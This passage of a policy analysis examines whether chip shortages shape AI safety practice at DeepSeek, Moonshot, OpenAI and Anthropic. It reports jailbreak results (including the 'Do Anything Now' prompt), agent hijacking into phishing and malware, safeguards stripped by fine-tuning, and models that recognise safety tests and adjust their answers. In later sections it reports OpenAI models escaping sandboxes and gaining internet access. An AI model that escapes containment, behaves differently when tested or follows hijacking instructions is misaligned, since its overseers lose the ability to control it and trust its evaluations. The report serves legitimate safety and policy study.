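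The company also designed its next model to need much less computation. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion for either. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until a new Pro model was ready. Going by active parameters alone, this cuts the computation per token by at least two thirds. Monitoring that required as much computation as Anthropic's early classifiers would have used only a small part of the amount freed. DeepSeek may have needed the rest to serve more users, but it could have run some monitoring.

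### What DeepSeek has published about safety

DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to look for serious dangers in their models before release, set up safety teams and be more open about how they manage risks. DeepSeek did not join the 2025 round, but this may have made little practical difference because nobody was enforcing the first commitments.

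The technical report on V3, published in the same month as the commitments, had no section on safety. The original R1 paper mentioned safety training only in passing. DeepSeek's most substantial safety results appeared eight months after R1's release, in the material that accompanied the *Nature* paper. The company had tested R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It rated R1's safety as moderate when the model ran alone, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and higher when R1 ran with a separate system that screens conversations. People who download the weights have no such system unless they build one. *Nature* reported that DeepSeek had added details about safety in response to the paper's reviewers.

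DeepSeek may do more safety testing than it publishes. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post cited an unnamed source who said the company had evaluated its models for risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks, but DeepSeek did not release the results. The tables of contents in its V4 and V4.1-Flash reports list sections on architecture, training and benchmark scores, but none on safety.

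| Release | Training chips DeepSeek named | Other claims about its chips | Safety results DeepSeek published |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | House committee: tens of thousands of restricted chips in use | No safety section in the report |
| R1, January 2025 | 512 H800s, plus A100s for preparation (disclosed in September 2025) | Same allegation | Benchmark and jailbreak tests (September 2025) |
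| V4, April 2026 | None | US officials: smuggled Blackwells; Huawei: Ascend chips for part of V4-Flash | No safety section in the report |

### Independent tests of R1 and V3.1

Early tests found R1's safeguards very weak, but some models from companies with far more chips did almost as badly. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco used an automated jailbreaking method on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. R1 complied with all 50. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model complied with 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86% and its o1-preview with 26%.

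*Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, examined attackers who can train a model further. The researchers removed R1's safeguards without degrading its answers. They also found the safeguards of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku easy to remove. Customers could train those three models only through services controlled by the developers, who could screen the training data or withdraw the service. DeepSeek had neither option for copies of R1 that people had downloaded.

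By September 2025, DeepSeek trailed the leading American developers by a wide margin in resisting malicious requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so V3.1 presumably did no better.

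CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions divert an agent from its user's task. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. That is some reason for caution about which tests the government chose to emphasise, but selective emphasis can't explain a gap as large as 94% against 8%. Cisco used different tests, so comparing its results with CAISI's gives only a rough picture of change over time. The comparison suggests that American developers greatly improved their defences against common jailbreaks during 2025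 and that DeepSeek did not.

In July 2025 the Chinese government's testers at CAICT also published evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. Most of the reported results are anonymized, so they are of little use for judging DeepSeek.

### Independent tests of V4-Pro

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covered only the model's abilities and cost. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in April 2026 and concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek had estimated three to six months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and V4-Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported. This difference is a reason not to rely on a developer's own choice of tests of ability or safety.

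DeepSeek's V4-Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. A person who jailbroke V4-Pro would therefore get a less capable assistant than one who jailbroke GPT-5.5. If the chip shortage contributed to DeepSeek's lag, it has made the company's weak safeguards somewhat less dangerous for now.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI tested V4-Pro's safeguards with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. But three kinds of jailbreaks, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

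The most successful attack had already been posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, so any screening the company applied to those conversations also failed. They did not report results for other developers' models, so the study cannot show how unusual V4-Pro was.

DeepSeek had enough computing power to find this weakness before release. Suppose that it had tried the known jailbreak 10,000 times, with 10,000 tokens per attempt:

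2 × 49 billion × 100 million ≈ 10¹⁹ operations

That is about a millionth of what V4-Pro's training run took. Checking V4-Pro against a public attack on its predecessor would have taken a few people and very few chips. DeepSeek either didn't check, or checked and released the model anyway. Protecting the model against attacks nobody has thought of yet is much harder, and no developer has fully managed it.

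### Neo Research's comparison of Chinese models

Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that evaluates AI safety, tested several Chinese developers' models in 2026. "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak about three years old, worked on V4-Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. This is some evidence that the chip shortage isn't the main reason for V4-Pro's weak safeguards, since a shortage would probably have weakened the other developers' models in similar ways.

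Moonshot is a more informative comparison than Alibaba, which is a much larger company, although Lin described its researchers as short of compute. Moonshot is a start-up like DeepSeek and faces the same export controls, yet its model passed a test that DeepSeek's failed. Its technicians may see little need for research on superintelligence, but the company evidently made sure that Kimi could resist a well-known attack.

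This evidence is limited because The Next Web does not give the number of attempts, and a developer can train a model to recognise one famous prompt without making it resistant to others. No one outside the two companies knows exactly how many chips each has. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found a contrast similar to Neo's on five common safety benchmarks, though a vendor's blog is a weak source. V4-Pro averaged 78.9 out of 100, while Kimi was effectively level with Anthropic's Claude.

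Neo also examined whether models notice that they are being tested, using a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat. Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its answers in 60% of cases, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%. The researchers attributed V4-Pro's low score to weaker reasoning, so DeepSeek does not deserve credit for it.

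These scores make Kimi's good behaviour in such fictional scenarios less reassuring, because it might behave differently in real use. They cast less doubt on the jailbreak result, because a model that refuses an old jailbreak when it recognises the prompt will probably also refuse when a real user tries it. Clement Neo, a co-founder of the laboratory, said that Western companies had invested heavily in research on test awareness and related risks, while Chinese companies had concentrated on capability benchmarks. Neo's explanation is about companies' priorities, which a shortage of chips could influence.

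### Does hiding chips also hide safety problems?

A developer that uses smuggled chips has a reason to keep quiet about its training. Whether such secrecy hinders safety reviewers in DeepSeek's case depends on what the company has withheld.

DeepSeek disclosed a great deal about V4's training, including the number of parameters and tokens, the learning rates, and the instabilities that disrupted the run and how its engineers dealt with them. It withheld the type and number of chips and the hours they ran. Those figures would let outsiders check whether DeepSeek's account of its hardware is plausible, as they could for V3, and would let investigators look for breaches of export law. But they would not help anyone find out whether V4-Pro will assist a terrorist. CAISI tested the model on H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, and confirmed that its set-up worked by reproducing one of DeepSeek's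 published scores. Struppek and colleagues needed only an account on DeepSeek's service for their tests.

Safety reviewers would learn more from the training data, which could show whether a model was trained on dangerous biology or learned habits from another company's model. DeepSeek describes V4's data only in broad categories such as web pages, code and scientific papers. It would have a reason to be vague even if the United States lifted every restriction on chips, because the White House and the leading American laboratories have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one).

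DeepSeek's own record is also evidence against a close link between hidden hardware and missing safety results. The company named the chips used for V3 but not those used for V4, and it published no safety section for either model. Its safety reporting was already thin before it had any known reason to hide its hardware. The exception was the *Nature* paper, which included both hardware details and safety results because DeepSeek had submitted its work to outside reviewers. Three releases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that reviewers' demands improved DeepSeek's safety reporting more than openness about chips did.

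Developers with plenty of lawful chips keep similar secrets. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. But it published a long account of its safety testing, including work by outside experts who had looked for dangerous abilities. A company can evidently report on safety while keeping its hardware secret, so DeepSeek's silence about chips does not explain why it published so little about V4's safety. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's weights to itself, which made that model harder for outsiders to study than V4.

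Hidden hardware is more likely to obstruct a safety review when the reviewer needs the developer's cooperation. An auditor might want to visit a data centre to see whether thieves could steal an unreleased model, or ask for records of an accident during training. A company with smuggled chips would find it awkward to work with CAISI, because an engineer who described such an accident to its staff might have to tell the Commerce Department which machines were involved. These problems are hypothetical so far, and DeepSeek limits them by publishing its models' weights, which lets outsiders test each model after release. The problems would grow if DeepSeek stopped publishing weights or began using powerful models internally for months before releasing them.

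## Kimi K3: serving capacity and the decision to publish weights

Publishing a model's weights helps outside reviewers, but the developer loses most of its control over who uses the model and how. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, days after it ran short of chips to serve new subscribers. The timing fits the theory that a chip shortage pushes developers towards open weights, but other facts about Moonshot and its competitors fit it less well.

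### From full servers to open weights

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, more than three times as many as Kimi K2 used a year earlier. Moonshot released it on 16 July through its own online service. Three days later it stopped taking new subscribers because demand was close to its capacity, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Existing subscribers kept access, but many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expected that serving K3 to millions of people a month would take billions of dollars' worth of chips and energy.

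A developer in this position can ration access, raise prices or look for more hardware. It can also publish the weights so that companies with their own chips can run the model, as Moonshot did on 27 July. Willison (2026) noted that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to companies hosting AI models, was soon offering K3 from seven providers, most at Moonshot's own prices. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls this an amplifying effect, because other companies can offer the model to people whom Moonshot lacks the hardware to serve.

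Moonshot AI can still earn money when others run K3. Under the licence, companies that sell access to AI models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The licence also requires products with very large audiences or revenues to display the name "Kimi K3".

The July shortage did not cause the decision to publish K3's weights. Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen report in *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable* that Moonshot was already calling K3 the world's largest open-weight system when it unveiled the model. Moonshot paused subscriptions only later. It had also published the weights of earlier Kimi models. A shortage could have influenced the decision only if Moonshot expected it. Moonshot probably did, since Chan says Chinese laboratories talk about their limited compute "all the time".

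### The chips behind K3

Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web. Several sources said they were H200s. Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors, denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement or say which chips it involved. The chips' location is unclear.

US officials allege that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, used Blackwell chips. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the company had acquired servers containing GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reported this as an accusation that Moonshot had broken US export rules. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios' comments "entirely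 unfounded".

Anonymous sources support part of the allegation. Three people told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips including Blackwells, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company could get access to Blackwells through Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware adds that Moonshot reportedly used Blackwells in the data centres of two Chinese firms (*China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot reportedly had to link eight-chip servers across several sites.

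Whether Moonshot broke the law depends on how it got access to the chips. Renting GB300s in Thailand was generally lawful in July 2026, because BIS did not extend its controls to rented compute until November. Buying them would have breached US rules, and the person familiar with Moonshot did not say whether the company rented or bought them. It is harder to find a lawful explanation for Blackwells inside China, because sending them there required a US licence. US rules also forbid knowingly using goods that someone else exported illegally, so Moonshot could still have broken the law if it only rented such chips.

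Moonshot could probably have trained K3 without any Blackwells. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If Alibaba's chips were H200s running at 40% of their peak speed, each would have performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

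This leaves out trial runs, but it suggests that Moonshot had enough chips to train a leading Chinese model but too few to sell it. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot serves users with H20s and recommends at least 64 of them to run K3.

Moonshot may have paid a great deal for extra capacity afterwards. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes loan records, obtained by Bloomberg, that show an August deal to rent 32 servers with B300s, another Blackwell chip, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for $64.8 million. Bloomberg put the price at roughly 350% above the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner. Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records after Bloomberg asked about them. If the records are accurate, Moonshot badly needed chips a month after it published K3's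 weights, too late for these servers to have helped train the model.

### What Moonshot gave up

While K3 ran only on Moonshot's own service, the company could look for signs of misuse, close accounts, strengthen its filters, replace the model with a corrected version or switch it off. Chiacu and colleagues note that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns in June 2026, which was possible because Anthropic had kept the weights. Nobody can withdraw K3 now that its weights are public, and if Moonshot publishes a safer version, people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

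Some oversight remains because few people can run K3 at home. A model of this size takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, so most users have to go through a hosting company that can read and block their requests. Anzen Research, which audited K3, warned that some of its results on refusals reflected the provider's filters rather than the model. But a user whom one host turns away can try another, and a group that wants no oversight can rent its own machines. At $3 per chip-hour, 64 chips would cost about $190 an hour, which a criminal gang could afford but a casual user could not.

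Moonshot could have asked the larger hosts to do some of the monitoring. It can impose terms on them because they need a separate agreement. But its public licence covers payment and branding, and its only restriction on misuse is that users must obey the law. The separate agreements may contain more restrictions on misuse. When Moonshot published an earlier model, K2.6, it also released a test suite to check that hosts were running the model correctly, according to AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion*. A similar suite could check whether hosts had working safeguards, and would take very little compute.

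### Safety tests before and after publication

The most informative safety test before publication was a joint one by the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They examined K3's hacking ability while the model was available only through hosted services. One test asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

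The team also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, using at most 100 million tokens. At Moonshot's prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, that would cost between $300 and $1,500, so an attacker who needed ten attempts would spend at most $15,000. A real company might be a harder target, because the simulation had no defenders and its designers had made sure a way in existed.

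K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers published that finding on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. Moonshot could have delayed the release to improve the safeguards, although anyone with the weights could later have removed the safeguards through further training. The testers had also found K3 well behind the leading models, which Moonshot could reasonably treat as a reason to release the weights.

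Publishing the weights made further tests possible. The joint team had run only a selection of its cyber tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and UK AISI planned to examine the model more fully once the weights were public. The security company Irregular ran its own copy, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was strong at short technical tasks, including forging certificates and exploiting browsers. Anzen Research found that K3 almost always recognised that it was being tested, and that its rate of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations. These tests help people decide whether and how to use K3, but they came too late to inform Moonshot's decision to publish it.

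Moonshot took more precautions with the next version, K3.1 Pro. Its staff had called safety research overrated in May, but when the company introduced the model in October, it announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the problems in the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Removing dangerous knowledge suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse, because anyone who wants the knowledge back has to supply the missing training. The comparison suggests that Moonshot had enough compute to train a second version partly to test the effect of its precautions.

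The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on the browser test on which the two governments had measured 32% for K3, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The set-ups may have differed, but the gap is large. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to the same report, so the new model presumably inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Caution by one company also does little if a competitor publishes a more capable model, and an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own hacking test.

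Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises as other companies' closed models improve, so Moonshot can publish models with greater hacking ability over time and still meet its aim. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Software companies with access to the closed models have about that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can look for them with a similar model that nobody monitors.

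### Why Moonshot published

Chan thinks limited compute makes open weights more attractive to Chinese developers but does not fully explain their choice. Reputation is another reason. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies, which trail the leading developers, have won users' trust and worldwide adoption by publishing their work, at some cost in revenue. Foreign customers who would hesitate to send confidential data to a Chinese company can run K3 on their own machines or use an American host.

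Publishing the weights may cost Moonshot little revenue. Its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August, the month after it published K3, and it was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Moonshot might have earned more by keeping K3 closed, but its servers were full, so it would have needed more capacity first. The company also plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, and wide adoption could help persuade investors.

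State policy also favored publishing weights. President Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the Shanghai conference in July, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promoted K3. But Moonshot had been publishing weights for at least a year by then, so Xi's speech cannot have started the practice, though official approval probably made it easier to continue.

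Researchers often like to publish, too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work and that openness helps attract them. Moonshot competes for the same people. There is less evidence about its own staff, though the company ended its announcement of K3.1 Pro's weights by promising to keep advancing open intelligence.

K3.1 Pro offers a rough test of the scarcity explanation. Moonshot charged a third less for it than for K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and introduced a faster version alongside it. A company still turning customers away would be unlikely to cut its prices, so Moonshot's shortage had probably eased, yet it still published the weights on 4 November. It is uncertain that the shortage had eased, because K3.1 Pro needs less computation for long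 texts, and competition from companies hosting K3 may have forced prices down.

Other developers' choices also show that a chip shortage is neither necessary nor sufficient for open weights. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of data centres, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI. Alibaba's researchers were short of compute, by Lin's account, but the company kept Qwen3.6-Max closed on the day that Moonshot published K2.6, according to AI Beat. In July, three days after Moonshot released K3, Alibaba promised to publish the larger Qwen3.8. No licensed H200s had reached Alibaba when Washington reviewed the programme in May, so its shortage is unlikely to have changed much between the two decisions. Competition from K3 is a more natural explanation for the promise.

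| Developer and model | Chip supply | Position | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, K3 | Too small to serve new subscribers | Behind the leaders | Published |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6-Max | Short | Behind the leaders | Withheld |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8 | Short | Behind the leaders | Promised |
| Amazon, Ergo | Ample | Behind the leaders | Published |
| Anthropic, Claude in spring 2026 | Short | Leader | Withheld |

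Whether a developer leads or trails its competitors explains these choices better than its chip supply does. A leader can charge high prices for access to a model that nobody else has, so it loses a lot by giving the model away. Anthropic kept Claude's weights private even when it rationed paying customers' use in spring 2026. A follower has less to lose and can gain users by publishing its weights. Scientific American notes that OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models but reserve their most capable ones for services they control. Qwen3.6-Max is the exception in the table, perhaps because Alibaba sells cloud computing and can earn money by hosting its models.

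Chip shortages may still contribute indirectly by keeping Chinese developers behind. If so, US export controls help create a group of trailing companies with good reasons to publish their models. Fedasiuk argues that denying these companies hardware reduces their ability to serve people around the world directly. Open weights partly offset that effect because American and other foreign hosts supply the chips. The model is then under less control than if Moonshot had served everyone itself.

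### Beijing's proposed limits on model exports

The Chinese government may make it harder to publish weights. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights and private technology of a large model if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists training on "important data" as a further condition. This broad category covers information that bears on national security or public safety.

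K3 would qualify by its number of parameters. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model had reached the limit on training operations by 20 October, partly because developers short of compute build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. K3 uses less than 4%. Only four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, but others may soon, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. A developer could avoid the parameter limit by building a model just below it.

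The ministry's stated reasons include preventing terrorists and other malicious groups from using AI to attack critical infrastructure. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on large models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Under the plan, models already public would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI would receive automatic licences as soon as the developer registered them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If that provision remains, officials would learn of a release in advance but would not normally stop it.

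ChinaTalk pointed out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro a week after the proposal and published its weights during the month-long comment period. There is little sign that it hurried, though, since it published the weights twelve days after launch, compared with eleven days for K3. Registration for exports of the listed technologies became compulsory on the day of the announcement. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

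A stricter final rule would remove the workaround for the chip shortage that Moonshot used in July. The company would have to serve its foreign users itself, and the new US limits on rented compute would make it harder to find the chips abroad. Moonshot would keep the ability to monitor K3's successors and withdraw them if something went wrong. How much safer that would make them depends on how Moonshot used that ability, and K3's safeguards did not stop the British and American testers even while the company had full control of the weights.

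## OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-supplied developers: a comparison

American developers can buy the best chips lawfully, and the largest have far more of them than Moonshot or DeepSeek. OpenAI's record doesn't fit well with the idea that developers neglect safety mainly because they lack chips. The company refused chips to its best-known safety team in 2023 and 2024 and spent less time on testing in 2025. Then, in 2026, it added expensive monitoring while it was too short of chips to accept some new customers.

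### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, puts the share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

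How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. The promise covered a share of the compute "secured to date" in July 2023, a fixed amount that would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI's compute doubled in the first year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the new total, and 5% of it would be 2.5%. A share of 1% to 2% is below both and fits only a promise to provide most of the compute near the end of the four years. OpenAI closed the team with three years to go.

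Kahn also reports that OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. This supports the ChinaTalk reader's claim that big laboratories fix research budgets in advance. Superalignment was competing with other researchers for chips that OpenAI's managers allocated.

Five sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence in the company. Another said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, internal politics reduced the team's access to chips.

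Most of these people were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Although OpenAI is one of the best-supplied companies in the world, this is the clearest case of a chip shortage limiting safety research at any developer.

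### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had for testing new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. For o3, which OpenAI was about to release, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

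A chip shortage is unlikely to have caused the change. OpenAI had far more compute in 2025 than in 2023, and basic evaluations need so little that even a much smaller developer could run them. Automation probably explains part of the change, but it can do little to speed up trials that measure whether novices do better at laboratory work with a model's help, because those trials need volunteers and take weeks.

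Days after the report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he welcomed the update. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions, but the executives who choose between a longer test and an earlier launch are also responsible for the company's growth.

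### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a different model it was preparing, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives these two events as the reasons for slowing down.

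OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company kept its largest planned run on hold longer while it tried smaller ones. It also isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models could use tools. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

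OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. This is close to the overhead of Anthropic's early classifiers and far above that of its later ones, though OpenAI's system looks for misbehaviour by the model itself and Anthropic's looks for misuse by customers. Suppose that OpenAI had about as much compute as all of China, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimate, and that a tenth of it did monitored work:

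2.8 million × 10% × 20% = 56,000 H100-equivalents

On the same assumptions, DeepSeek would need 2% of its chips to copy the system, the same share as OpenAI, because the number of chips needed rises and falls with the amount of work monitored. It would not need 56,000 chips, which could exceed its whole alleged stock of restricted chips.

The new containment failed within weeks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on 20 September a research model in training exploited a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

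OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems said (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

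These measures took up OpenAI's time and chips, but it adopted most of them after an accident. It also launched GPT-6 Astra by early September, about a month after finding that Astra models might be at the Critical level. California has sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth and speed above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations are untested. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems, and one of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning run.

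### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Its models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after they were accidentally connected to the internet.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

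Anthropic is also holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research is exempt, so safety researchers can use the model two weeks before capabilities researchers can.

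Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training starts. But Anthropic had told investors in October, in its share-offering filing, that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even the post accepts that the company postponed something. The post also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Investors did not seem to consider the delay expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

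A pause in training is weak evidence about the effects of chip supply, because it requires no chips and may free some for other work. Moonshot could postpone a training run as easily as Anthropic could. Both would mainly lose time, and Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The hold on releases is harder to interpret. A developer that lacks the chips to serve a new model loses little by withholding it, and may prefer to give safety as the reason. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, when it was also rationing customers' use of Claude, so a chip shortage might have made that decision easier. A shortage is a less plausible motive for the hold in November, when Anthropic was returning rented chips.

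### Who loses when chips run short

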